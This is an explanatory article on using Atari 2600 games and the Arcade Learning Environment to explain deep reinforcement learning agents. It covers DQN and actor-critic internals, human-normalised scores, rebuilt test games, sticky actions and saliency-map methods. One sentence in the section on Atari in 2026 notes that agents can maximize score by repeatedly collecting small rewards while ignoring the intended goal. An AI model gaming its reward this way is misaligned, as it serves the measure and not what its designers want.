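# Atari games as a testbed for explaining deep reinforcement learning agents

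## What is the Arcade Learning Environment, and what is inside an agent that plays it?

The Arcade Learning Environment (ALE) is free software that turns games for the Atari 2600, a home video game console from 1977, into tasks for programs that learn by trial and error. Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues introduced it in *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012) to test whether one learning method could cope with many different games. Such a program, called an agent, observes a situation, takes an action, receives a reward (a number, often zero) and then faces a new situation. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that adjusts an agent to maximize its total reward.

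In deep reinforcement learning, the agent is a neural network with several layers. Training, rather than a programmer, produces the rule it plays by, which consists of a million or more unlabeled numbers. Much of the research into why these agents act as they do has used Atari games.

### The console and the interface

The Atari 2600 had a 1.19 MHz processor, cartridges that typically held 2 to 4 kilobytes of code, and 128 bytes of working memory. It had no memory for a picture, so the game program had to compose each line while the television's electron beam was drawing it. A screen in the ALE is 210 pixels high and 160 wide, with 128 possible colours. Storing one would take 29,400 bytes, about 230 times the console's working memory. The 128 bytes, called the RAM state, instead hold quantities such as positions, lives and score, which the program uses to redraw the picture. Machado, Bellemare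 and colleagues (2017) point out in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* that the RAM state and the joystick input together are enough to determine what the emulator will do next.

The ALE runs on top of Stella, an open-source program that imitates the console on a modern computer. By default it gives the agent one screen image (a frame) at a time, at 60 frames per second of game time. According to the Farama Foundation's current documentation, *Environments*, users can also request a greyscale image or the RAM state. The agent responds with a joystick action. The stick has three positions on each of two axes, and the single button is either pressed or not, which makes 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 actions. Many games ignore some of these actions, and the ALE can leave those out. *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015) lists all 18 for Boxing but only four for Breakout,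 where a paddle at the bottom of the screen bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. The four are moving left, moving right, pressing the button to serve the ball, and doing nothing.

The reward is usually the change in the game's score from one frame to the next. In Pong, a missed ball gives the opponent a point and the agent a reward of −1. In Breakout, an agent that misses the ball loses a life but its score doesn't change, so it loses only the points it might have scored later.

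An episode runs from a reset to the end of the game, or to a limit on the number of frames. Bellemare and colleagues needed the limit for games like Tennis, where an agent could prolong an episode forever by never serving. The ALE can also save and restore a game's complete state. Because the games contain almost no chance, current versions of the ALE by default sometimes repeat the agent's previous action instead of executing the new one, a feature called sticky actions.

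### One decision, from screen to joystick

The first learning agents on the ALE mostly used hand-designed features. One set divided the screen into 16 by 14 tiles and recorded whether each colour appeared in each tile. This gave 28,672 yes-or-no features, each with a plain meaning, and the agent learned how much weight to give them. The deep Q-network (DQN) that Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues presented in *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (2015) instead learned its own features from the pixels, and it outscored the best earlier learning methods on 43 of 49 games. Learned features have no names attached, which is much of the reason these agents are hard to explain.

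A DQN playing Breakout chooses an action only on every fourth frame and repeats it on the frames in between, so it makes 15 decisions per second. This frame skipping saves a lot of computation, because running the emulator for a frame takes much less computation than running the network.

Next, DQN's software simplifies the picture. The console could display only a few moving objects at once, so some games drew certain objects on even frames and others on odd frames, and the slow fade of a 1970s television screen hid the flicker. An agent that saw only one frame might miss half of the objects. For every pixel, the software therefore takes the larger of the colour values in the current frame and the one before. It then keeps only brightness and shrinks the image to 84 by 84 pixels, reducing it from 33,600 pixels to 7,056. If two objects differ in hue but not in brightness, the network cannot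 tell them apart by colour, so explanations of its play should not assume that it can.

A single processed image of Breakout shows where the ball is but not whether it is rising or falling, and the paddle may need to move differently in the two cases. DQN therefore takes the four most recent processed images as its input, and the differences between the ball's positions give its direction and speed. The images are four frames apart, so together they cover about a fifth of a second. DQN has no other memory of the game, so earlier events can affect its decision only if they left a visible trace on the screen, such as a missing brick.

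The stack goes into a convolutional network. Each convolutional layer slides small grids of weights, or filters, across its input and records how strongly each patch matches each filter, with negative results set to zero. The sizes in DQN are as follows:

- The first layer has 32 filters of 8 by 8 pixels, which move four pixels at a time and produce 32 maps of 20 by 20 numbers.
- The second has 64 filters of 4 by 4, which move two steps at a time and produce 64 maps of 9 by 9.
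- The third has 64 filters of 3 by 3, which move one step at a time and produce 64 maps of 7 by 7.
- A fully connected layer of 512 units then takes in all 3,136 numbers from those maps.
- The output layer has one number for each valid action, so four for Breakout.

Each number in the third layer depends on a patch of 36 by 36 pixels, less than a fifth of the image. The network can combine information about a ball near the top of the screen and a paddle at the bottom only in the fully connected layer. That layer also holds about 95% of the network's weights, roughly 1.6 million of 1.7 million.

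Each output is an estimate of the reward that the agent will collect from now on if it takes that action and then plays as well as it can. The agent takes the action with the highest estimate. (In the 2015 tests it ignored the estimates 5% of the time and acted at random.)

### Values and policies

Reinforcement learning describes what the network computes in terms of policies and values. A policy is the rule by which an agent picks an action from what it observes. A value is an estimate of future reward, either from a situation *s*, written V(*s*), or after taking an action *a* in that situation, written Q(*s*, *a*). Distant rewards count for less than near ones. DQN multiplies a reward by 0.99 for each decision between now and the reward, so a point that arrives a hundred decisions from now (a little under seven seconds) counts for about 0.37 of a point.

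DQN is a value-based agent. It learns Q, and its policy is just to choose the action with the largest Q. After each move, training has two estimates to compare. One is the network's original output for the action. The other consists of the reward *r* that actually arrived plus the discounted value of the best action in the new situation *s′*, and it should be slightly better because it contains a piece of real experience. Training changes the weights so as to shrink the squared difference:

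( *r* + γ max Q(*s′*, *a′*) − Q(*s*, *a*) )²

Here γ is the discount factor, 0.99, and the maximum is over the actions *a′* available in *s′*. The training program samples at random from the last million stored moves (experience replay) and uses an older copy of the network for the values in *s′*, because learning tends to become unstable otherwise. Each game has its own network, which trains for 200 million frames, or about 38 days of play at normal speed.

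Mnih and colleagues give an example of the finished outputs from Pong. While the ball was travelling towards the agent's paddle, every action had a value of around 0.7. As it came closer, the value of "up" stayed high and that of "down" fell to −0.9, because if the agent had moved down, it would have missed the ball and lost a point.

These numbers are not quite forecasts of the score, because Mnih and colleagues limited every reward during training to between −1 and 1 so that the same settings would suit every game. A Breakout brick worth seven points therefore counts the same as a brick worth one. The estimates are also too high. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) compared DQN's values with the rewards that the trained agents went on to collect, and reported overestimates in all 49 games, some of them enormous. The agent still played optimally in Pong. It picks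 the action with the largest output, so an error that raises every output by the same amount doesn't change its choice.

Actor-critic agents learn a policy directly and a value beside it. The best known of the early ones is A3C (asynchronous advantage actor-critic), from Mnih, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues (2016), in *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Its convolutional layers feed two separate outputs. The actor gives each action a raw score, or logit, and a function named softmax turns the logits *z* into probabilities:

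π(*a* | *s*) = exp(*z*ₐ) / Σ exp(*z*ᵦ), with the sum over all actions *b*

The critic gives a single number, V(*s*). During play the agent draws its action from the probabilities, so the same screen can lead to different moves. After a few moves, training adds the rewards received to the critic's estimate for the situation reached, then subtracts the critic's estimate from before those moves. The result estimates the advantage. Training makes the action more likely if the advantage is positive, meaning the action turned out better than expected, and less likely if it is negative.

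A3C runs many copies of the agent on many copies of the game at once, which supplies the variety of experience that DQN gets from its store of old moves. A2C is a variant in which the copies wait for each other and update the network together. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) limits how far one round of training can shift the policy. All three have an actor and a critic. Some actor-critic agents also have a recurrent layer, which carries information from one decision to the next, so they are not limited to the last fifth of a second of play.

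To explain an agent, one needs to know which of these outputs is being explained. A DQN outputs an estimate of reward for each action, and an explanation can identify what on the screen raises or lowers that estimate. A logit is not measured in units of reward, and adding 5 to every logit leaves the policy unchanged. In an actor-critic agent, the critic estimates reward but does not affect the choice of action once training is over. Part of the screen could strongly affect the critic's estimate while barely affecting the actor's output.

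### Scores relative to a human

A good score is about 20 in Pong and tens of thousands in Video Pinball, so researchers rescale scores before they compare games. The human-normalised score puts random play at 0% and a reference human at 100%:

(agent − random) / (human − random)

For Breakout, the 2015 results were 1.7 points for random play, 31.8 for the human and 401.2 for DQN. That gives (401.2 − 1.7) / (31.8 − 1.7) = 399.5 / 30.1, or about 1,327%. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* reprints the scores for all 49 games, among them these five:

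| Game | Random | Human | DQN | Human-normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video Pinball | 16,256.9 | 17,297.6 | 42,684.1 | 2,539% |
| Breakout | 1.7 | 31.8 | 401.2 | 1,327% |
| Pong | −20.7 | 9.3 | 18.9 | 132% |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 307.3 | 15,693.4 | 2,311.0 | 13% |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0.0 | 4,366.7 | 0.0 | 0% |

Later agents have far surpassed DQN, but researchers still use the measure, and its percentages depend on both the game and the choice of human. The human was a professional games tester who had about two hours of practice on each game and played without sound, for at most five minutes at a time. In Video Pinball this tester did barely better than random play, so the formula divides by a small number and the percentage becomes very large. In Pong the best possible result is 21 points to nil, which comes to only 139%. *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*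 gives 30.5 as the human score for Breakout, and with that figure the same DQN would reach 1,387%. These effects carry over to averages over many games. DQN's mean over the 49 games was 241%, and its median was 93.5%.

### What it can mean to explain an agent

An agent can get a high score by playing in many different ways, and an explanation is supposed to narrow them down. Researchers have not agreed on how to classify explanations. Saulières (2025), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, reviews more than 250 papers and groups them by whether they explain a whole policy, a stretch of play or a single action. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) has groups for the important features of an observation, the critical steps of an episode, the most influential training data and policies that are readable in themselves. *TalkToAgent* (2025) distinguishes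 feature importance, expected outcomes, counterfactuals and policy-level explanations. Most explanations of Atari agents address at least one of four questions: which inputs matter, what the network represents, what rule the agent follows, and what it would do if things were different.

In their 2015 paper, Mnih and colleagues describe a DQN playing Breakout that dug a tunnel through the side of the wall, so that the ball went behind the wall and destroyed many bricks by itself. The network's value estimate was about 17 while the agent was clearing the lowest bricks. It rose to about 21 just before the ball broke through and passed 23 afterwards. They attribute the rise before the breakthrough to the agent anticipating the bricks the ball would soon destroy.

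The rise in value might depend on the gap in the wall, the ball, or the digits of the score, which also change as the wall comes down. To find out which inputs matter, a researcher can alter each of these in the image and see whether the value changes.

Finding out what the network represents requires looking at its inner layers. Some pattern among the 512 units might be present exactly when there is a tunnel. Finding such a pattern would not prove that the agent uses it, since a network can carry information that doesn't affect any output.

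The goal of searching for a rule is to find one that a person could read, such as "send the ball towards the column with the fewest bricks left". Saulières distinguishes intrinsic explanations, where the policy is readable from the start, from post-hoc ones, which are produced after training. A common post-hoc method is to train a simple surrogate, such as a decision tree, to copy the agent's choices. A surrogate can match the agent's choices on nearly every ordinary screen but arrive at them in a different way, so its rule tells us much about the network only if the two also agree on unusual screens.

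We can also ask what the agent would do if the game were different. A counterfactual explanation, as Saulières defines it, identifies which part of the input would have to change for the output to change. To test the tunnel example, one could open the same gap on the other side of the wall, changing nothing else. If the network has learned something general about tunnels, the value should rise there too. If it doesn't, the original rise was probably tied to one place on the screen, and "anticipation of breaking out" overstated what the network had learned.

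## Why study explanation on Atari, and what does it make easy or hard?

A researcher can fairly easily stop a game of Breakout, open the same gap on the other side of the wall, let the agent carry on, and repeat this as often as they like. This convenience is much of the reason research on explaining deep reinforcement learning settled on Atari games. But the games also have properties that make explanations harder to check than the simple graphics might suggest. For example, in the original versions, an agent can play well without looking at the screen.

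### What makes Atari convenient

Machado and colleagues give three reasons for testing agents on Atari. The games are varied, people find them challenging, and independent developers made them, so researchers could not have designed them, even unintentionally, to suit their own methods. Researchers who study explanation have further reasons to use Atari.

Atari games show few objects on the screen. Pong, for example, has two paddles, a ball and two scores. A researcher can therefore list nearly everything the agent might be reacting to, which nobody could do for a street filmed from a car. Many readers also know roughly how to play, so they can tell when an explanation is odd.

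The networks are also small, so a researcher can run one on thousands of altered screens in a short time. Training used to be the greater obstacle, since the usual 200 million frames took days of computing. With a current reimplementation of the games, an agent can now train for 100 million steps in under an hour on one graphics processor. Faster training matters because a pattern in one agent may be an accident of its training run, and the only way to find out is to train several more.

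Many researchers use the same Atari games, so an agent's score can be compared with published scores. If an agent scores about as well as others of its type, an explanation of it probably isn't describing a botched training run. If someone replaces a network with a readable rule, the difference in score shows how many points the replacement loses.

Researchers can run controlled comparisons by saving a game, letting the agent choose an action, then restoring the game, changing one thing and letting the agent choose again. Any difference between the two choices then comes from the change, or from chance if the agent picks its actions at random. Researchers can control for chance by fixing the random draw or averaging over many draws. According to the Farama Foundation's *ALE Release Notes* (2026), the ALE gained a function for writing directly to the console's memory in September 2021.

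A program can read object positions from the game's memory and use them to label millions of screens without anyone marking the objects by hand. Researchers use these labels to test what a network's activations encode.

### Archives and rebuilt games

*An Atari Model Zoo for Analyzing, Visualizing, and Comparing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Such, Madhavan and colleagues, 2018) provides trained agents so that other researchers don't have to train their own. The archive holds agents from seven algorithms on 55 games, with at least three training runs for each. The algorithms include DQN, A2C and two evolutionary methods, which improve a network by making random changes to its weights and keeping what works. All seven use DQN's three convolutional layers, with some differences near the output, so if two agents have learned different things, the network architecture is unlikely to be the cause.

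For the five algorithms they trained themselves, Such and colleagues saved each network before training, after one, two, four, six and ten hours, and after 400 million and one billion frames. They also saved it when it reached the human score, if it did. Researchers can therefore compare agents with equal training or agents that play equally well. Each saved agent comes with 2,500 steps of recorded play, including the screens, the RAM states and the network's activations, so some analyses don't require running the network.

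Such and colleagues used these tools to compare strategies in Seaquest, where the player steers a submarine. A2C and the two evolutionary methods had learned the same mediocre strategy, while Ape-X, a stronger relative of DQN, visited quite different situations. They also found a unit in an Ape-X network that seems to detect submarines. Submarines appear in the image patches that activate the unit most, but this doesn't establish that the agent uses it to choose a move.

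The archive uses unmodified games. Changing a rule would have required programming in the console's assembly language, so Such and colleagues tested robustness by adding noise to the images instead.

Tosch, Clary and colleagues (2019) rewrote Breakout, Amidar and Space Invaders in *Toybox* so that a researcher can pause a game, export its state, edit it and resume. They used this to test whether an agent digs tunnels in Breakout on purpose. For each brick in the wall, they removed the other bricks in its column, which left a tunnel one brick short of completion, and counted how many steps a trained PPO agent needed to hit the remaining brick.

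An agent that aims for tunnels should finish one on the left about as fast as one on the right. The PPO agent tested here cleared one column near the centre very quickly, and the column beside it and some bricks in the upper left more slowly. The rest all took about the same time. The agent sent the ball to predictable places whatever the wall looked like, so tunnels can appear in an agent's play without the agent aiming for them. The test covered only this agent and doesn't establish what the 2015 DQN was doing, but it shows that a video of tunnelling is weak evidence of a plan.

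The same agent coped with most of the 72 launch angles that Tosch and colleagues tried, including ones that may never have occurred in training. When the ball's path was nearly vertical, though, the agent sometimes stayed still in the middle and bounced the ball straight up and down without making progress, which few people would do.

*OCAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2023) keeps the original games and adds a list of the objects on the screen, with the category, position, size and colour of each. It has two ways of finding the objects. One searches the picture for known colours, since most Atari objects have a fixed colour, but it misses anything hidden or blinking. The other reads the RAM state and is about 50 times faster.

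The bytes come without labels, so for the second method Delfosse and colleagues had to find which ones encode object positions. They let agents play while the colour method tracked the objects, and looked for bytes that changed along with an object's position. They also altered bytes one at a time and watched what moved. Raw bytes are often not enough, because some games store a position as a grid cell plus an offset, and Kangaroo stores the player's height partly as a category. At publication the RAM method covered 44 games. On seven of them, its agreement with the colour method had an F1 score of 94%, a measure that counts both missed and spurious objects.

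An object list can still leave out something the player needs. The mazes of Pac-Man and Ms. Pac-Man are not in the RAM state, so OCAtari's list for Ms. Pac-Man gives the ghosts' positions but not the walls between them and the player.

The newest of these resources is *JAXtari*, also spelled JAXAtari. Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026) rewrote more than 45 games to run entirely on a graphics processor, where thousands of copies can run at once. Training for 100 million steps takes under an hour from pixels and under 17 minutes from object lists. Researchers can also change parts of the games that they can't change with HackAtari, an earlier tool that alters the original games through their memory. For example, the original Kangaroo doesn't keep the positions of its ladders in RAM, but a few lines of code can move them in JAXtari.

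In exchange, researchers give up exactness. JAXtari's timing and collisions can differ slightly from the originals, and researchers can't directly transfer an agent trained on an original game to the JAXtari version. PPO agents had similar learning curves in both versions of 15 games, which is good evidence that the tasks are comparable, but the agents may still differ. Delfosse and colleagues also warn that some edits change which policy is best. An agent whose score falls after such an edit may still have learned the original game well.

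### Properties that make explanation harder

Tosch and colleagues concluded from observation that the enemies in Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man, move in fixed loops, probably read from a table. The position of one enemy therefore predicts the positions of the others. If an agent turns back whenever an enemy approaches, recordings of its play can't show whether it is reacting to that enemy, to another across the maze, or to a pattern that marks the time. Moving one enemy should separate these possibilities, but if the game does use a table, the enemy will jump back to its scheduled place on the next step. Toybox offers other movement rules for this reason. Pong has a similar problem because the opponent's paddle follows the ball, so the agent can roughly judge the ball's height from either one.

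Most games also show the score on the screen, so the network sees the digits too. If an explanation of a Breakout agent highlights them, the network might be using the score to judge how far the game has progressed, or it might just be responding to bright shapes near the top of the screen. OCAtari has an option that removes scores and similar displays from its object list. However, players need some of these displays. Seaquest, for example, has a gauge for the submarine's oxygen, and a player who ignores it will lose lives.

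The objects that matter most are often tiny. When DQN's software shrinks the screen, an object of eight pixels, roughly the size of Pong's ball, ends up with one or two. Even a slightly blurred heat map will cover both the ball and its surroundings. Small objects also make such maps awkward to score. A common measure divides the area two boxes share by the total area they cover. If a box two pixels wide and four high is off by one pixel sideways, it scores 4/12, or 33%, whereas a 20-by-20 box with the same error scores about 90%. Delfosse and colleagues tested two neural networks that learn to find objects without labels, and in Tennis these had F1 scores of only 4% and 40%.

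The rewards can also mislead an observer. When a ghost catches the player in Ms. Pac-Man, the reward is zero, as it is when the player misses the ball in Breakout. *AtariBench* (Fu, Huo and colleagues, 2026), which tested models that take both images and text, added a written message about lost lives because the reward often doesn't reflect them. A DQN gets no such message, so it can learn to avoid ghosts only through the points it fails to score afterwards.

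How much the agent values escaping ghosts depends on when training episodes end. Mnih and colleagues ended each episode when the agent lost a life, so getting caught meant no further reward. Machado and colleagues recommend continuing until the game is over. A spare life then matters mainly because it makes the game last longer, and DQN's discounting nearly erases that benefit because a point that arrives a minute from now counts for about 0.0001 of a point. The remaining harm of getting caught is that it interrupts play and makes the agent start again from a different place. Two agents could therefore both run from ghosts but assign very different values to being caught.

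The limit on rewards during DQN's training can also make a natural-sounding explanation wrong. Eating a vulnerable ghost is worth at least 20 times as many points as eating a pellet, but DQN learns from the same reward for both. If it chases ghosts, the larger bonus can't be the reason.

In Private Eye, a detective game, the reason for a move may lie far in the future. Lintunen and Machado (2026) estimate in *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* that fetching the gun, an important step in the case, takes about 600 correct decisions in a row. With DQN's discount factor, a reward 600 decisions away counts for about 0.2% of its size. The value estimate at the start would barely differ between the right street and a dead end, so explaining that estimate would reveal little about why one street is better. In Montezuma's Revenge, reaching the key in the first room takes about 70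 decisions, so its reward would still count for about half its size. The difficulty there is mainly that an agent pressing buttons at random hardly ever reaches the key.

Finally, most of the games do not generate new levels. Breakout starts with the same wall every time, and Montezuma's Revenge with the same room. When the room is always the same, "go right at the ladder" and "go right at this spot on the screen" produce the same play, so we can't tell from watching the agent which rule it learned. The ALE offers alternative modes and difficulty settings for many games, some of which change the rules. But in the Farama Foundation's table of settings, about a quarter of the roughly 100 games, including Montezuma's Revenge, have just one mode and one difficulty.

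### Determinism, the Brute and sticky actions

The Atari 2600 had no source of randomness. In the original ALE, each game starts in the same state, and the same joystick actions always lead to the same result. Some of the researchers on Machado and colleagues' paper developed the Brute, an algorithm designed to exploit this predictability.

The Brute builds a tree of everything it has tried, in which each node is a complete history of the game so far and each branch is a possible next action. Because the game is deterministic, trying an action once is enough to learn what reward it brings and where it leads. The Brute works backwards from the ends of the branches to find the best total score available from each node. It then replays the best sequence found so far, occasionally taking a random action to look for a better sequence. The stored histories include the screens, but the actions already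 determine what the screens show, so the Brute never has to recognize a ball or an enemy.

Machado and colleagues gave the Brute and DQN 50 million frames each on five games, and averaged the scores of the last 100 episodes. They did this once with the deterministic games and once with sticky actions:

| Game | Brute, deterministic | Brute, sticky | DQN, deterministic | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
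| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

In the deterministic games, the Brute got about twice DQN's score in Asterix and Space Invaders but did worse than DQN in the other three. In an earlier comparison under different rules, it beat the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games. So a high score in a deterministic game does not show that an agent responds to what happens on the screen.

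DQN could still memorize a game even though it takes the screen as input. If a game always unfolds in the same way, each screen identifies a moment in it, and a network could learn which button to press at each moment. The network might then use an enemy's position only to tell how far the game has progressed. Erasing that enemy from the image would change the agent's move, and an observer would naturally conclude that the agent was avoiding the enemy. The table suggests that DQN did not rely heavily on memorized timing in these five games, since its scores hardly changed when the timing became unpredictable.

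With sticky actions, the emulator ignores the agent's new action with probability 0.25 in each frame and repeats the last one that it executed. Consider a memorized plan of 100 actions, one per frame, where each action differs from the one before. The plan runs as intended only if the emulator accepts the new action all 100 times:

0.75¹⁰⁰ ≈ 3.2 × 10⁻¹³

That is about 3 in 10 trillion. A plan that repeats the same action for long stretches is less fragile, because repeating an action changes nothing if the plan was to repeat it anyway.

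Most agents choose an action only every fourth frame, which makes sticky actions less disruptive than this example suggests. In each of the four frames, the emulator has a 25% chance of repeating the old action until the new one gets through, after which the new one continues. An action is lost completely only if the old one repeats in all four frames, which has a probability of 0.25⁴, or about 0.4%. In a plan of 100 such decisions, the chance that every action gets through for at least one frame is about 68%, but the chance that they all start on time is still 3 in 10 trillion. Sticky actions therefore mostly disrupt timing, and an agent that watches the screen can usually correct for a delay of a frame or two.

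Machado and colleagues considered several other ways to add randomness. One is to start each game with a random number of frames in which the agent does nothing. After that the game is as deterministic as before, so methods like the Brute still do well, and in Freeway the idle frames have no effect. Another is to replace some of the agent's actions with random ones. This is harsh in Q\*bert, where a single wrong hop sends the player off the edge of a pyramid. With sticky actions, a Q\*bert agent can send "do nothing" before it lands near the edge, and the old action will probably have stopped by the time it could make the player fall.

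Sticky actions change only which joystick action reaches the game. The enemies in Amidar still follow their loops, the opponent's paddle in Pong still follows the ball, and the score is still on the screen. An agent can no longer rely on one long memorized sequence of actions, but it can still memorize a response to each familiar screen, and nearly every screen is familiar because there is only one layout.

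They also slightly complicate explaining an agent from recordings. The move on the screen may be a repeat the emulator imposed, so one has to record both the action the agent chose and the action the game received.

Not everyone uses sticky actions. The Farama Foundation's documentation gives a repeat probability of 25% for the current version of each game, but 0% for the older "NoFrameskip-v4" version, which it describes as the most popular. Fu and colleagues switched sticky actions off in 2026 to remove randomness from their comparison. So two papers on the same game may be about agents that had very different opportunities to memorize.

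### Where Atari stands in 2026

The ALE is still under active development. Version 0.12.0, released in May 2026, can run in a web browser, and it extended support for running many games at once to graphics processors. PyPI, the public index of Python software, now lists version 0.12.1, which supports more than 100 games.

*Agent57* (2020) reported the first agent to beat the human benchmark on all 57 games of the standard set. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook, credits this to a "meta-controller" that adjusts how the agent learns in each game. Agent57 needed a lot of play to reach these scores. In Alien, where the human score is about 7,100, it scored about 3,100 after a billion frames and about 253,000 after 90 billion, or some 47 years of play at normal speed. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) introduced a successor, MEME, that scored about 41,000 in Alien after 200 million frames.

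The human benchmark is fairly easy to beat, so *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares agents with human world records instead. On a capped scale where random play is 0% and the world record is 100%, the best agent averaged about 77%.

Researchers also test how much an agent can learn from little play. *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025) describes the usual test, Atari 100k, which allows 400,000 frames (a little under two hours) on each of 26 games. In *Simulus* (2025), an agent under this limit beat the human score on 13 of the 26. It scored 149 in Breakout, where the human scored 31, but its 687 in Alien was below the human score.

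A few games remain hard for agents that learn from a single running copy of the game. Lintunen and Machado trained one such agent, Wayfarer, for 200 million frames on ten games chosen for their difficulty. Its median human-normalised score was 69%. On five of the ten, including Private Eye and Montezuma's Revenge, no agent in the comparison beat the human. In Pitfall!, none of the agents scored above zero.

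General-purpose models haven't replaced specialized agents here either. Fu and colleagues tested models including Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 on 30-second stretches of 20 games, pausing the game while each model decided. PPO agents, each trained for a single game, were available for 16 of the 20 games and came first on 14 of those. The general models write a short thought before they act, but this doesn't necessarily make their decisions easy to explain. Fu and colleagues found that some decisions followed outdated text from earlier in the game even when it conflicted with the current screen.

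Explanation research mostly uses games that agents already play well, such as Pong and Breakout. If an agent plays well, something in its network must produce that play, and an explanation method ought to be able to find it. It is hard to tell whether an odd explanation of a weak agent comes from a flaw in the method or in the agent.

It remains unclear what most agents have learned, because their scores don't show it. Machado and colleagues point out that in some games an agent can even maximize its score by repeatedly collecting small rewards while ignoring what a person would consider the goal. Delfosse and colleagues describe the ALE as "far from being solved" despite agents' superhuman scores, because agents often score lower on slightly changed versions of a game, even easier ones.

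## What do saliency maps of Atari agents show?

A saliency map is a heat map over the screen that shows how much each region affects the network's output. Researchers use these maps to find out which inputs an agent's choices depend on. They can compute a map from gradients, from the effect of removing an object or blurring part of the image, or from an attention layer built into the agent. These methods measure different quantities, so two maps of the same agent on the same screen can differ even if both are calculated correctly.

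### Gradients and missing objects

A network's output is a complicated function of thousands of pixels, but if the pixels change only very slightly, their effects roughly add up. Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, write this approximation for a DQN's estimate near the current screen *s*₀:

Q(*s*, *a*) ≈ *w*ᵀ*s* + *b*, where *w* = ∂Q(*s*, *a*)/∂*s* at *s*₀

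Here *w* contains one number per pixel. If brightening a pixel by 0.01 would raise Q by 0.002, that pixel's number is 0.2. A gradient map, also called a Jacobian map, colours each pixel by the size of its number. Making one takes little compute, because a single backward pass through the network, like those used in training, gives all the numbers.

*Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* contains early saliency maps from two moments in Enduro, a racing game. Its network computes the value of a situation and the advantages of the actions in two separate streams of layers, then adds them to get Q. When the road was clear, the map for the value stream highlighted the road, the score and especially the horizon, where new cars appear, while the map for the advantage stream was nearly empty. When a car was directly ahead, the advantage map had highlighted areas too. This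 makes sense because steering matters only when there is a car to avoid, but two moments from one agent are too few to show that the pattern is general.

Gradient maps are often speckled and hard to read. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues point out in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2018) that the gradient can correspond to a physically meaningless change, one that produces an image the game would never show. A gradient also describes the effect of a tiny change in brightness, whereas a person usually wants to know what would happen if, say, the ball weren't there. A network might hardly respond to a slightly dimmer ball but respond strongly to a missing one.

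Iyer and colleagues therefore remove whole objects. Their software slides a small picture of each kind of object across the screen to find where it matches, a technique known as template matching. It then paints over one object *O* with the background colour and runs the network again:

*w* = Q(*s*, *a*) − Q(*s* without *O*, *a*)

If moving right is worth 5 with a ghost on the screen and 6 without it, the ghost gets a score of −1. Iyer and colleagues call objects with positive scores "good" and those with negative scores "bad". In their example from Ms. Pac-Man, the gradient map highlighted only a vague region, while the object map shaded individual objects by importance. Object maps take more computation when there are more objects, but there are usually few.

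The method can find only objects that someone has supplied a picture of, and it doesn't explain why the agent preferred one action to another. In the ghost example, removing the ghost might also raise the value of moving left from 4 to 5. The ghost would then lower the value of both moves without affecting the choice between them.

### Blurring part of the screen

Greydanus and colleagues wanted a method that needs no list of objects. The simplest option is to cover each part of the screen in turn with a grey square, but a square has edges and a colour of its own, which the network might react to. They blur a small area instead. For a frame *I* and a pixel (*i*, *j*), the altered frame is

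Φ(*I*, *i*, *j*) = *I* ⊙ (1 − *M*) + *A* ⊙ *M*

*A* is the whole frame after a Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of 3 pixels. *M* is a mask of values between 0 and 1 that is highest at (*i*, *j*) and falls off in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 pixels. The symbol ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel. The altered frame is therefore most blurred at (*i*, *j*), and 15 pixels away the mask is about 1% of its peak. If the ball is at (*i*, *j*), the blur smears it, making its position uncertain.

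The network then runs on both versions of the frame. If *z* stands for the actor's logits on the original and *z*′ for its logits after the blur, the saliency of the pixel is

S = ½ ‖*z* − *z*′‖² = ½ Σ (*z*ₐ − *z*′ₐ)², with the sum over all actions *a*

Greydanus and colleagues compute a separate map for the critic from ½ (V − V′)², and show the actor's map in blue and the critic's in red. For the actor's map, they use logits because these gave sharper maps than probabilities. To save time, they compute a score only at every fifth pixel in each direction and enlarge the result. The agent's input is 80 by 80 pixels, so this takes 16 × 16 = 256 blurred copies of every frame.

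Suppose an agent has three actions with logits (2.0, 0.5, −1.0), and blurring some region changes them to (1.4, 0.9, −0.9). The differences are 0.6, −0.4 and −0.1, so

S = ½ (0.36 + 0.16 + 0.01) = 0.265

After the blur, the first action still has the highest logit, but its probability falls from 79% to 59%. An agent that samples its actions from these probabilities would choose it less often, while an agent that always takes the top action would play the same move. A bright region therefore shows where a blur changes the output, but not necessarily the decision.

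A blur that lowers all three logits by 1 doesn't change the policy, but its S is 1.5, nearly six times the score in the example.

### Scoring relevance to the chosen action

Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Your Move*, designed SARFA (specific and relevant feature attribution) to address this problem. They illustrate the problem with a chess position. Removing White's queen changes the value of every move, so earlier methods highlight the queen even though it has nothing to do with the move the program chose.

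SARFA combines two measures. The first, specificity, applies a softmax to the Q-values and measures the drop Δ*p* in the chosen action's share after the image is changed. With an actor's logits in place of Q-values, the action's probability falls by Δ*p*, which is 0.20 in the example.

The second, relevance, looks at the other actions. SARFA applies a softmax to these alone, before and after the change, and measures how far the two sets of shares differ using the Kullback–Leibler divergence *D*, which is zero if they are identical. A large *D* suggests that the region mostly concerns actions the agent didn't take. SARFA converts it to *K* = 1/(1 + *D*), which is 1 when nothing has changed and approaches 0 as the difference grows. The final score is the harmonic mean of the two measures:

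S = 2*K*Δ*p* / (*K* + Δ*p*)

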